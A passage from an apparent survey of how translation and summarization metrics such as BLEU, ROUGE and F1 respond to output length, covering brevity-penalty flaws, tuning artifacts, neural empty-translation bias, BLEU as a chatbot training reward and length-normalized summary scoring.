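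In the real case, a length ratio of 0.97 gives a penalty of about 0.97, so the shorter version scored about 30.2 before the penalty, higher than the longer version's 29.6. When the longer version was the baseline, the test could therefore reward the shorter version's precision without penalizing its brevity. When the shorter version was the baseline, longer replacements probably gained by reducing a penalty that already applied.

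#### Worse on both genres, better overall

The second case involved Arabic news articles and weblogs. Researchers commonly assumed that a system tuned separately for each kind of text would do better than one general system. Chiang and colleagues tuned one version on news, one on weblogs and one on a mixture. They then translated a mixed test set twice, once with the version tuned for each document's genre and once with the mixed version for everything.

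| Test documents | Mixed version: BLEU (length ratio) | Specialists: BLEU (length ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 47.9 (1.14) | 51.1 (0.98) |
| Weblogs | 16.3 (0.87) | 16.8 (0.95) |
| All | 31.5 (0.97) | 30.4 (0.96) |

The specialists won on news by 3.2 points and on weblogs by 0.5, yet lost by 1.1 points on the two together.

The mixed version produced about 1.35 English words per Arabic word regardless of genre, which was more than in the shortest news references but less than in the weblog references. Its weblog translations were therefore too short, and the brevity penalty reduced the score on the weblogs alone by 14%. On the combined set, the extra words in the news translations offset most of this shortfall, so the penalty was only 3%.

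The specialists' penalty on the combined set was about 4%, so the difference in penalties accounts for only about 0.3 of the 1.1 points. Most of the rest must come from pooled precision. News was much easier to translate, and the mixed version put a larger share of its words in the news text, where each word was more likely to match.

The mixed version did this without being designed to and without knowing which genre a sentence came from. A team that knew the genres could do it on purpose by writing long translations of the easy documents and short translations of the hard ones. Its system would be mediocre on each genre but would get a higher BLEU score on the whole test set.

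#### Deleting a tenth of the input

In the third case, Chiang and colleagues let their Chinese–English system skip source words, a feature many systems already had. BLEU on the test set rose from 39.3 to 40.1, a statistically significant gain. Tuning had led the system to delete 7.7% of the words.

Some of these deletions were improvements, since some Chinese grammatical words have no English counterpart. In one sentence, the system had split the name "Magsaysay" into pieces and translated part of it as "wheat Georgia", and the new version left that part out. Other deletions lost information. A sentence about urban construction as a new focus of foreign investment in Qinghai became "become new foreign investment hotspot", which mentions neither the construction nor the province.

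The higher score could therefore reflect better translations, a flaw in BLEU, or both. Both the number of matching n-grams and the precision had risen, which suggested that at least some of the gain came from better translations.

To isolate the flaw, Chiang and colleagues built a version of the system that had to either translate every word of a sentence or delete the whole sentence. It handled each sentence independently and couldn't move information from a deleted sentence to another, so the reader lost everything a deleted sentence said. After tuning, this version deleted 10.2% of the words in the development set and 8.6% in the test set. Its BLEU score on the test set was 39.1, not significantly different from the original system's 39.3.

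BLEU did not penalize the deletions because removing a sentence with few matches raises the pooled precision of the whole set, and longer translations elsewhere can make up the missing length.

Most of the other metrics that Chiang and colleagues tried penalized sentence deletion. METEOR, for example, fell from 59.2 to 57.2. The exception was the F-measure program that Turian and colleagues used, whose score rose slightly, from 41.0 to 41.3. A metric that measures recall can still reward deletion if it pools its counts across sentences. When the metric matches single words, removing a sentence raises pooled F1 if the fraction of its words that match is less than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.41, deleting any sentence in which fewer than about 20% of the words match would raise the score.

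### The strict brevity penalty

Chiang and colleagues proposed a small change to BLEU. Before adding up the lengths, their version limits each candidate's length to that of its reference:

strict length ratio = Σ min(cᵢ, rᵢ) / Σ rᵢ

Here cᵢ and rᵢ are the candidate and reference lengths for sentence i. The strict ratio replaces c/r in the usual penalty formula.

If a system writes 15 words for one sentence and 5 for another, and each sentence has a 10-word reference, the output and the references both total 20 words, so BLEU's ordinary brevity penalty is 1. The strict version counts only 10 of the 15 words in the longer output, so the counted total is 10 + 5 = 15. The ratio is then 15/20, or 0.75, and the penalty is exp(1 − 1/0.75), or 0.717.

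If one system had produced A, B and C for three different sources, its output would total 35 words against 30 reference words, and it would receive no ordinary brevity penalty. The strict version counts only 5, 10 and 10 of those words, so the ratio is 25/30 and the penalty is 0.819.

Papineni and colleagues pooled lengths so that short sentences wouldn't be penalized disproportionately. The strict version largely avoids that problem too, because a missing word counts as one word out of the total whether its sentence is short or long. But it no longer lets length vary freely from sentence to sentence, as they wanted. If a system writes 11 words for one 10-word reference and 9 for another, its score is now multiplied by 0.949, even if both translations are good.

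The change resolved the first case without retraining. The two versions scored 28.0 and 27.8, and the sign test no longer gave the contradictory result that each was better than the other. For the mixed-genre case, Chiang and colleagues retuned the systems on strict BLEU. The specialized systems then scored higher on news (49.9 to 49.6), on weblogs (15.7 to 15.3) and on the two combined (29.5 to 29.3).

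The deletion experiment shows most clearly how the scoring rule had affected the systems. The table gives results on the test set.

| System may delete | Tuned on BLEU: words deleted | BLEU | Strict BLEU | Tuned on strict BLEU: words deleted | Strict BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 39.3 | 36.9 | 0% | 37.1 |
| Words | 7.7% | 40.1 | 37.1 | 5.0% | 37.3 |
| Whole sentences | 8.6% | 39.1 | 34.5 | 0% | 37.5 |

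When Chiang and colleagues rescored the existing outputs, the gain from deleting words shrank to an insignificant 0.2 points, and deleting sentences cost 2.4 points. After retuning on strict BLEU, the system could still delete sentences but deleted none in the test set, and it deleted about a third fewer words. The remaining 5% may be mostly useful deletions, such as dropping grammatical words with no English counterpart, but only human judges could confirm that.

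BLEU with the strict penalty still pools precision over the test set, so it is only partly decomposable into sentence scores. It also penalizes long outputs only through lower precision. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores prevents extra length in one sentence from offsetting a short output in another. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) reports that such averages agree better with human ratings than pooled scores do, and suggests that pooling may introduce a bias related to sentence length.

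Averaging requires a usable BLEU score for each sentence, but a single sentence often has no four-word sequence that matches the reference, which makes the geometric mean zero. Researchers who wanted to tune systems sentence by sentence had the same problem.

The original penalty is still in use. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) computes BLEU with sacreBLEU 2.5.1, a common scoring library, and gives the same formula that Papineni and colleagues published in 2002.

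### Can human ratings show that a metric handles length correctly?

Researchers normally validate a metric by checking whether it ranks systems as human judges do. Chiang and colleagues did this with data from a 2007 translation workshop, covering translations into English from German, Spanish and French. BLEU's correlation with human judgments, averaged over four kinds of judgment, was 67.1%, and strict BLEU's was 71.9%.

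They also tested a new metric, the 4-gram recognition rate, which counts matching n-grams of one to four words, subtracts a penalty for inserted words, and divides by the number of n-grams in the reference. The denominator doesn't depend on the candidate, so the metric is decomposable by sentence. Its correlation was 71.6%.

Then they varied the penalties. The best setting they reported gave a correlation of 78.9%, matching the best metric in their comparison. At this setting, the metric subtracts 1 for each word missing from the candidate and adds 0.9 for each spurious word inserted into it. This reward has no upper limit. With a 10-word reference, adding 38 words of nonsense to the end of a perfect translation would double its score.

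Chiang and colleagues didn't recommend this version. They assumed that it did well only because the data contained too few systems, and asked readers to treat all their correlations with caution, including those that favored their own metrics. It probably also did well because the workshop teams had no incentive to add nonsense to their systems' output. If every system is built to translate well, a longer output may be one that leaves less out, and a metric that rewards length will look accurate.

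The same caution applies to the evidence for putting almost all the weight on recall, since it also came from ordinary systems. Song and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2013, after some of their improved versions of BLEU lost their advantage when used to tune a system. They suspected that workshop data contained too many similar systems, most of them tuned on BLEU, and called it "inherently dangerous" to design a metric from such data alone.

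Chiang and colleagues suggested adding a few straw-man systems, with very short or very long translations, to the data that researchers use to validate metrics. Human judges would presumably rate these systems badly, so a metric that rewarded nonsense words would rank the longest one far too high, and its correlation with human ratings would drop. *Languages Still Left Behind* used a related check on a translation benchmark, scoring dummy translations that only copied named entities. Some of these translations were empty.

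## What happened to length when BLEU and ROUGE became training objectives?

Tuning on BLEU led Chiang and colleagues' system to delete whole sentences, but other factors also affected length. Some tuning procedures pushed translations away from the right length even when BLEU would have kept them there, and neural translation models proved much more strongly biased toward short output than BLEU is.

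### Tuning one sentence at a time

A statistical translation system scored each candidate translation by adding up weighted features, such as how probable the English was and how many words it had. Tuning meant choosing the weights that gave the best BLEU score on a development set. The standard method, minimum error rate training (MERT), optimized BLEU over the whole set but could handle only a few weights. By 2011 researchers wanted to tune thousands, which pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) made possible.

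PRO learns from preference pairs, using a metric instead of a person to choose the better translation. The system lists up to 1,000 translations of each sentence, and PRO samples 5,000 pairs from the list. It discards pairs whose scores differ by less than five points and keeps the 50 with the largest differences. It then looks for weights that rank the better translation in each pair higher, translates the development set again and repeats the process, adding the new translations to the old ones.

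The metric has to score single sentences, where BLEU is often zero. PRO therefore uses BLEU+1, which adds one to both counts in each precision:

pₙ = (matching n-grams + 1) / (n-grams in the candidate + 1)

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) found in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* that PRO's translations from Arabic were consistently too short. On news and web text with four references, the length ratio on the development set was 0.981. On recorded talks with one reference, it was 0.958, or 0.952 when they swapped the development and test sets.

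Training on BLEU+1 produced short translations partly because of its smoothing, which adds one to both the number of matching four-word sequences and the total number. A 5-word candidate contains two such sequences, so if neither matches, smoothing raises its four-word precision from zero to 1/3. A 10-word candidate contains seven, so with no matches its precision rises only to 1/8. BLEU+1 doesn't change the brevity penalty to account for this larger gain for short candidates, so the penalty no longer balances their precision.

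The other part came from scoring each sentence separately. A translation slightly longer than its reference loses precision and gains nothing in return, so it is safer to keep every sentence slightly short. These small shortfalls add up over a whole test set. Ordinary BLEU avoids this by pooling lengths across sentences, which had also helped make it possible to raise scores by deleting sentences.

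Nakov and colleagues tried several fixes. One added a word to the reference length, to match the extra n-gram in the precision. Another removed the ceiling on the brevity penalty, so that exp(1 − r/c) rises above 1 and becomes a bonus when the candidate is longer than the reference. They also had PRO score each sentence as part of a larger running text, which approximates BLEU on the whole set. Each table cell gives the length ratio on the development set, followed by BLEU on the test set.

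| Tuning method | News and web | Talks | Talks, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO with BLEU+1 | 0.981; 48.45 | 0.958; 26.34 | 0.952; 26.45 |
| PRO, one word added to reference length | 0.988; 48.65 | 0.987; 26.38 | 0.991; 27.10 |
| PRO, no ceiling on the penalty | 0.992; 48.81 | 1.024; 25.63 | 1.033; 26.40 |
| PRO with whole-set BLEU | 1.000; 48.59 | 1.000; 26.20 | 1.000; 26.74 |
| MERT | 0.997; 48.48 | 1.005; 25.84 | 1.003; 26.88 |

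Using BLEU+1 on single sentences caused most of the length bias. With whole-set BLEU, PRO reached a length ratio of 1.000 on all three development sets. MIRA, another tuning method, normally has no length bias, but when it used BLEU+1 on single sentences, its length ratios fell from about 1.00 to between 0.974 and 0.986. Those ratios were still higher than PRO's with BLEU+1, so something in PRO itself may have added to the bias.

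The largest gain in the table is 0.65 points, from 26.45 to 27.10. The length ratio on that test set rose from 0.945 to 0.982, which raised the brevity penalty factor from about 0.943 to 0.982. Dividing each score by its factor gives the precision part of BLEU, which fell from about 28.0 to 27.6. The whole gain therefore came from a smaller penalty, and the added words matched the reference less often than the earlier ones. A reader might still prefer the longer translations because they leave less out, but Nakov and colleagues reported no human ratings.

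They couldn't recommend one fix for all data, and suggested trying several and keeping the one whose length ratio on the development set was closest to 1. This doesn't guarantee the right length on other data. In the first experiment on talks, optimizing whole-set BLEU gave a length ratio of 1.000 on the development set but 1.011 on the test set, where the references were shorter relative to their sources. BLEU fell slightly as well.

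### How preference pairs filled up with nonsense

Adding one to the counts matters less in a long sentence, so the same researchers tuned PRO on only the longer half of the development sentences, expecting the length problem to shrink. Instead, BLEU on the test set dropped by about three points, while MERT and MIRA were unaffected. In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) traced the drop to the pairs PRO was learning from.

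In the first round, the better translations in each pair averaged 45.2 words and the worse ones 44.6, so PRO learned to favor longer translations. It overshot so far that by the third round the worse translations averaged 261 words, about five times the length of the references, and their BLEU+1 scores had fallen from 37.6 to 2.2. One of these "monsters" should have been a sentence about strength in unity, but it kept repeating unrelated phrases about Pearl Harbor and the names of two Egyptian doctors.

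PRO couldn't recover because it keeps the pairs with the largest score differences, and the difference between a decent translation and a monster is very large. These pairs soon displaced all the others. Training on them teaches a system that 261 words of nonsense are worse than a normal translation, but provides almost no information about which of two normal translations is better. PRO also keeps old translations from round to round, so the monsters never left the pool.

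BLEU+1 didn't cause the problem this time. MIRA used the same score on the same long sentences and reached 47.59 BLEU, nearly as good as before. PRO scored only 21.35 with a whole-set version of BLEU, which had fixed the short translations earlier. That was far worse than its score with BLEU+1.

The most reliable fix was to reject any pair whose two translations differed by more than five words. This raised BLEU from 44.70 to 48.09 and cut the standard deviation over three runs from 0.266 to 0.021. Choosing pairs at random instead of by score difference also eliminated the monsters and raised BLEU to 47.87. On the full development set, where monsters hadn't been a problem, random choice lowered BLEU by 0.2 points and a length limit lowered it by at most 0.1, so Nakov and colleagues recommended the length limit as a default.

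They also mentioned that MERT can produce extremely long output when the metric emphasizes recall, as METEOR does.

### Neural models and the empty translation

Neural translation systems replaced statistical ones in the mid-2010s. They had a length bias that didn't come from BLEU, because their usual training doesn't involve BLEU. A neural model learns to predict each next word of human translations, and its score for a complete translation is the sum of the log probabilities of the words:

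s(e) = Σ log P(eᵢ | earlier words, source sentence)

A log probability is never positive, so every additional word lowers the score. The model also assigns a probability to stopping at each point. If it sets that probability too high early in the sentence, a translation that breaks off can score higher than a complete one.

A system can't score every possible translation, so it uses beam search. At each step it extends its best partial translations by one word and keeps only the top few. The number it keeps is the beam size. A wider beam examines more candidates, which usually improved translations in statistical systems. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems for eight language pairs and found that beyond some beam size the translations got worse in almost every case, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. The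 best size ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, explains that the model gives short sentences higher scores and a wider beam is better at finding them.

In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) followed this process in one sentence, whose correct translation was "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". The empty translation had a score of −10.1. Stopping immediately ranked 622nd among the model's options for the first step, so a beam of 10 would drop it. A beam of 1,000 would keep it, and by the third step the correct translation already had a lower score than the empty one. At the start of a sentence, the model has to estimate how much log probability the rest of the translation will use up, and it can't correct that estimate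 later.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with a slow but exact search that finds the highest-scoring translation. Each added word lowers the score, so the search can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one. They used it with a standard neural model to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those with more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

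With a beam of 10, the same model never produced an empty translation and had a BLEU score of 30.3. The search missed the model's highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and the output was good partly because of these misses. With exact search, which always finds the highest-scoring translation, BLEU was 2.1. A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8% of the sentences.

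Banning empty output didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. The model chose words well when the length was fixed in advance. On the 48.3% of sentences for which every search finished in time, exact search limited to the reference length scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

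### Length normalization and word rewards

Developers usually corrected this bias during the search, leaving the trained model as it was. Murray and Chiang described three methods. In these formulas, m is the number of words in the translation:

Length normalization: s′(e) = s(e) / m

Google's 2016 system: s′(e) = s(e) × (5 + 1)^α / (5 + m)^α

Word reward: s′(e) = s(e) + γm

If a 5-word translation scores −3.0 and a 10-word one scores −5.0, the shorter one wins. Length normalization divides each score by its word count, giving −0.6 and −0.5, so the longer one wins. A word reward adds γ for every word, and the longer translation wins once γ exceeds 0.4. Google's formula lies between no correction and something close to normalization, depending on α.

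Length normalization came from work on recognizing chords in audio, and the word reward came from statistical translation. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), some later versions reward words relative to an estimate of the translation's proper length.

Unlike normalization, γ has to be tuned. After each batch of sentences, Murray and Chiang raised γ if the output was shorter than the references and lowered it if the output was longer. This procedure doesn't use BLEU or any other measure of quality. The right value ranged from about 0.35 to 1.2, depending on the language pair and beam size, so they advised tuning γ for every new model.

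The Russian–English results show how much depended on length. The table gives BLEU with the length ratio in brackets.

| Correction | Beam 10 | Beam 100 | Beam 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 (0.90) | 23.3 (0.84) | 3.7 (0.31) |
| Length normalization | 26.2 (0.96) | 26.3 (0.96) | 25.3 (1.02) |
| Word reward | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.5 (0.98) | 25.7 (1.02) |

Without a correction, 37.3% of the translations at a beam of 1,000 were empty. The length ratio was 0.31, at which the brevity penalty multiplies the score by about 0.11. Dividing the BLEU score by that factor gives a precision score of roughly 34, compared with 28 at a beam of 10. Precision rose because empty translations contain no wrong words. The brevity penalty caused the entire drop in BLEU, and without it this system would have had the highest score in the table.

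The same arithmetic makes the word reward's success look more modest. At a beam of 10, it raised BLEU by 1.6 points, but the precision part fell from about 27.8 to 27.0. METEOR also rose, from 30.9 to 32.0, as expected given its emphasis on recall.

BLEU and METEOR moved in opposite directions when length normalization was applied to output that was already long enough. Murray and Chiang's English–French system had a length ratio of 1.03 at a beam of 10 without any correction. Normalization raised the ratio to 1.06, lowering BLEU from 25.8 to 25.4 but raising METEOR from 47.8 to 48.4. A moderately wider beam helped this system because it shortened the translations to the length of the references. At a beam of 100, the ratio was 1.00 and BLEU was 26.1.

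Koehn and Knowles found that length normalization raised the best score for five of their eight language pairs, but quality still declined at very large beams. When Stahlberg and Byrne combined it with exact search, translations were about the right length (a ratio of 1.03), but their BLEU score was 36.4, below the 37.0 from a plain beam of 10. They concluded that normalization steers the search toward the right length without fixing the model, which still fails to detect that an empty translation leaves everything out.

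### Overlap metrics as rewards

Reinforcement learning can also train a neural model directly on an overlap metric. Google's 2016 translation system used a reward called GLEU, the smaller of precision and recall. This equals the number of matches divided by the length of the candidate or the reference, whichever is longer. On single-word matches, candidate A scores 0.50, B scores 0.80 and C scores 0.45, so neither the very short nor the very long candidate scores highest.

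However, GLEU treats outputs shorter than the reference differently from longer ones. In a shorter output, wrong words don't lower the score, so adding a doubtful word can only help. Deleting the two wrong words from B, for example, leaves its score at 0.80. Beyond the reference length, an extra word raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is higher than the candidate's current precision. Training on GLEU therefore encourages outputs at least as long as the reference, with little incentive to make them longer.

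ROUGE also became a reward. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues trained a summarizer on ROUGE-L, and in 2019 Makino and colleagues added a penalty for summaries that exceeded a length limit. This penalty trains a system to stay within the limit, whereas DUC's truncation let systems exceed it without lowering their scores.

### The return of BLEU in 2025

Earlier attempts to train on BLEU often led to unstable training and poor output, but reward models are expensive to build. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether BLEU could replace reward models in training chatbots to follow general instructions, which are much more varied than translation tasks.

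Chang and colleagues first measured how often BLEU agreed with people who had compared two chatbot answers. BLEU with references from five language models agreed with 74.2% of the choices, close to the 76% to 78% or so for two reward models. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with 65.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so length alone accounted for much of the agreement that any method achieved. They also found that neither of BLEU's two parts, precision and the brevity penalty, worked well without the other.

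BLEU agreed with people less often when the references were much longer than the answers. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were on average 1.6 times as long as the answers, and agreement was above 72%. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times as long, and agreement was 69.5%. Across the models that supplied references, agreement had a correlation of −0.78 with the difference in length. Chang and colleagues suspected that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that they obscure the useful signal.

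The brevity penalty is another possible explanation. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, making the answer 20% longer more than doubles the penalty factor, from 0.030 to 0.064. If the reference is 1.6 times as long, the same change raises the factor by only 31%. With very long references, BLEU mostly measures which answer is longer, and 69.5% is not far above the 65.1% from length alone.

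They started with three base models that their developers had not trained to follow instructions. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they used the 5,000 on which the base model had scored lowest. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of those with above-average BLEU scores. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward model and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate the reference answers directly. An LLM judge then scored all the models on four benchmarks. The table gives the average benchmark score, followed by the average answer length in tokens.

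| Base model | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0; 947 | 45.9; 554 | 44.6; 686 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2; 1,260 | 36.2; 701 | 33.8; 922 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2; 675 | 31.6; 764 | 32.2; 578 |

Models trained on BLEU scored within 2.4 points of those trained on the reward model for both Qwen models, and slightly higher for Llama. The difference in length was inconsistent. Training on BLEU produced answers that were 24% and 32% longer than training on the reward model did for the two Qwen models, but 24% shorter for Llama. Chang and colleagues didn't report the length of the base models' answers, so it isn't clear whether training on BLEU lengthened or shortened them. They also didn't train a model on BLEU without the brevity penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

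Still, the answers did not shrink to a few safe words or become extremely long, the way outputs had in the earlier cases. On Qwen, SFT produced the longest answers and got the lowest of the three scores. Several features of the setup probably helped. Each answer was scored separately, so a long answer couldn't make up for a short one. The program smoothed the counts by adding one, as BLEU+1 does, but this makes little difference in an answer of several hundred words. Training also made only one pass through the 5,000 prompts, and answers could not exceed 512 tokens.

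Training worked poorly with long references. In a smaller experiment on 1,000 prompts with the 7B Qwen model, training with the original references gave an average score of 45.3, and training with references from Claude gave 42.4. References from Gemini gave 34.6, barely above the untrained model's 34.3. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens over the full pool of prompts, which is more than the model was allowed to write during training. On many prompts, the model therefore probably could not avoid the brevity penalty, and its best option was to write up to the limit. This is a guess, because Chang and colleagues reported no output lengths for this run.

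They also tried the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L as a reward. With five references, this reward reached 41.6, while BLEU alone reached 44.2. They again gave no output lengths.

Two of the paper's co-authors compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the 7B model on 120 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The comparison didn't control for length, and the BLEU version's answers were longer on average across the benchmarks the prompts came from.

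## Did F1 and newer similarity metrics remove the length effect?

Neither F1 nor the newer metrics removed the length effect. When summarizers stopped writing to a fixed length around 2015, researchers replaced ROUGE recall with ROUGE F1, which penalizes a summary for words that aren't in the reference. At the scores that real systems reach, F1 still rises with length until a summary is much longer than its reference. Newer metrics, which compare meanings or learn from human ratings, also have length effects, and some favor short output.

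### Why neural summarizers gave up length budgets

DUC gave every system a length limit, but a neural summarizer learns from its training examples when to stop. Sun and colleagues found that neural systems had produced summaries of varying length since 2015, with few exceptions. They didn't think this was necessarily bad, because earlier studies had shown that people want different lengths for different purposes.

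Recall no longer made sense as a metric for such systems. In *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) chose F1 without a length limit because it penalizes longer summaries and doesn't require researchers to pick a limit. Recall without a limit unfairly favors longer summaries, and recall with a limit made results hard to compare because the limits differed between datasets.

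Their own experiments show how much the metric influenced length. On a set of news headlines scored with F1, their models wrote about 8 words on average, close to the references' 8.7, without any tuning for length. They then ran the same kind of model on DUC's 2004 headline task, which used recall over the first 75 bytes. This time they kept the model from stopping until it had written exactly 30 words. Only about 12 words fit into 75 bytes, so every summary was sure to fill them.

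F1 also made summary length something to tune. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) describes a system that copied the three sentences it ranked highest, which gave it high recall but low precision. The paper suggests that adjusting the number of sentences for each article might raise F1 further. Such a gain could come entirely from choosing length better, without any improvement in how the system ranks sentences.

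According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the field adopted F1 without further discussion.

### How F1 changes with length

Sun and colleagues tested the assumption on the CNN/DailyMail dataset, where the articles average 766 words and the reference summaries 53. They produced summaries of different lengths with four systems:

- Lead copies sentences from the start of the article.
- Random copies sentences chosen at random.
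- TextRank copies the sentences most similar to the others in the article.
- Pointer-Generator is a neural model that can both write new words and copy words from the article.

They tested the first three at length limits from 50 to 300 words, in steps of 20. They tested Pointer-Generator only up to 150 words because they had limited computing power.

Recall rose with length for every system, and precision fell. F1 climbed steeply at first and then declined slowly. Beyond about 100 words, writing more did not raise any system's F1. Most neural systems wrote fewer than 100 words, and in that range the F1 curves crossed, so which of two systems scored higher could depend on how much each one wrote.

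The formula for F1, 2m / (c + r), explains why the penalty is so weak. Adding a word raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above m / (c + r), which is half the current F1. Candidate B in the opening section had an F1 of 0.80, so each extra word needed more than a 40% chance of matching to raise the score. Only one in ten of C's extra words matched, so its score fell to 0.60. Real summarizers score about 0.40, so any chance above 20% is enough. Many of the words in a news article are common ones like "the" and "of", which match easily.

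Selecting sentences at random shows the effect most clearly, because it involves no skill at choosing content. This system's F1 rose from 0.245 at an average of 43 words to 0.296 at 85 words. If we treat the averages as a single summary with a 53-word reference, the 42 extra words added about nine matches. Roughly one in five of the extra words therefore matched, which is above the 12% to 15% needed to raise F1 at such low scores. Precision fell only from about 27% to 24%.

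### Comparing each system with random sentences

Sun and colleagues proposed dividing a system's F1 by the F1 of summaries made of random sentences, with the same average summary length. A result of 1.40 means the system scored 40% higher than random selection. They estimated the random score by averaging ten runs at each length and interpolating between the two nearest lengths.

They applied this to 16 systems whose average summary lengths ranged from 43 to 85 words. The table lists eight of them. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the article, and coverage discourages repetition when added to Pointer-Generator. The bottom-up systems first select the words that the summarizer may copy. The latent extractive system learns which sentences to copy, and its compressed version then shortens them.

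| System | Words | F1 | F1 of random sentences | Normalized F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent extractive, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
| Bottom-up, Transformer version | 53 | 0.410 | 0.266 | 1.541 |
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
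| Latent extractive | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| Lead-3 | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |

Many neural systems had scored below the Lead-3 baseline. Lead-3 has a higher F1 than Pointer-Generator with coverage (0.401 to 0.392), but its summaries are 23 words longer. When scores are normalized for length, Pointer-Generator leads by 1.403 to 1.351.

The correction also changes what the table implies about compression. Shortening the latent extractive system's sentences lowered its F1 by almost 5 points, but after normalization the compressed version ranks third of the 16 systems, ahead of the uncompressed one. TextRank also does better with the shorter limit, although it is the same program in both rows. The two bottom-up systems had the highest scores before and after the correction, and the latent extractive system beat lead-3 either way.

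Sun and colleagues rejected a simpler option, a penalty like BLEU's for missing the reference length, because it assumes that the reference length is ideal and any departure from it is a fault. They considered this a strong assumption for summaries. They also decided against dividing F1 by the number of words, because F1 doesn't rise linearly with length.

### Problems with the random baseline

Dividing a system's score by the score of random sentences favors short summaries. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that a system can more easily beat random sentences by a large percentage when both are short, because the random score is lower. Subtracting the random score instead would make some of the differences between systems much smaller. The compressed latent extractive system would score 0.117 and the uncompressed one 0.113. Lead-3 would still score lower than Pointer-Generator with coverage,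 at 0.105 compared with 0.112.

Normalization also seems to have overcorrected slightly, favoring shorter summaries, although 16 systems are too few to be sure. Across those systems, unadjusted F1 had a correlation of about 0.5 with summary length. Sun and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.2 after normalization, but recalculating it from the lengths and scores in their table gives about −0.2.

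The result also depends on how the random system reaches its target length. For the scores above, it copied only whole sentences. In a second version, Sun and colleagues cut off the last sentence at the length limit. They considered the effect the same, and Pointer-Generator with coverage still beat lead-3, but the two bottom-up systems in first and second place switched ranks. TextRank's advantage at the shorter limit fell from 7 points of normalized score to less than 4.

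Using only the average length repeats a problem with BLEU. Suppose a system writes 43-word summaries for half of the articles and 85-word summaries for the other half. Random sentences with those lengths would average an F1 of about 0.27, but the correction would divide by about 0.28, the score for random sentences at the average length of 64 words. The system's corrected score would be roughly 4% lower because its summaries varied in length, even if some articles needed longer ones.

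Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, checked the correction against human rankings of 14 summarizers. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The correction lowered ROUGE-1's agreement with the human ranking from 0.36 to 0.25 but raised ROUGE-2's from 0.19 to 0.23. Across 14 metrics, it raised agreement for some and lowered it for five. However, the human scores measured coherence (how well a summary's sentences fit together), so a correction meant to isolate the choice of content might reasonably not improve agreement with them.

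### An earlier warning from sentence compression

Researchers had found the same problem in human ratings of sentence compression, the task of shortening a single sentence. In *Evaluating Sentence Compression*, Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011) ran one system on 250 sentences at several compression rates, defined as the percentage of the original words that remain. People's ratings of both meaning and grammar fell steadily as the system deleted more words.

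This could have been a weakness of that system, so Napoles and colleagues shortened 50 sentences by hand to a range of lengths. Ratings fell again, especially below a rate of 40%. They concluded that people can shorten a sentence only so far before any further cut removes something important.

A difference of only five percentage points in compression rate could change a rating by up to 0.1 on a 5-point scale. In one published comparison, a system that kept 78% of the words scored 3.76 for meaning, while one that kept 69% scored 3.50. When Napoles and colleagues ran both at about 64%, the second system led by 3.94 to 3.83, but this difference was not statistically significant. The fair conclusion is only that the first system's advantage had disappeared.

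They proposed a rule that doesn't require a correction formula. Researchers may claim that system A beats system B only if A scores higher at the same length, or if A is shorter and scores at least as high. Under this rule, both bottom-up systems in the table above beat lead-3 because they are shorter and have higher F1. The latent extractive system also beats lead-3, though it is only three words shorter and scores only 0.8 points higher. The rule gives no winner between lead-3 and Pointer-Generator with coverage. Sun and colleagues' correction does give one, but only by assuming that random sentences show how much F1 to attribute to the extra 23 words.

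### Do people prefer longer summaries?

Sun and colleagues ran a pilot study of whether human ratings of summaries also depend on length. Online workers rated six systems' summaries of 60 news articles from 1 to 7 on several questions. Across systems, ratings of informativeness, or how well a summary captured the article's key points, had a correlation of 0.96 with average summary length. The system with the shortest summaries averaged 31 words and scored 2.96, while the one with the longest averaged 79 words and scored 3.36. However, the correlation comes from six systems whose scores differed by only 0.4 points.

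The workers didn't seem to object to the extra words. They also rated how efficiently each summary made its main point, with higher scores meant for less wordy ones. Those ratings tended to rise with length too, although the correlation of 0.73 wasn't statistically significant with so few systems.

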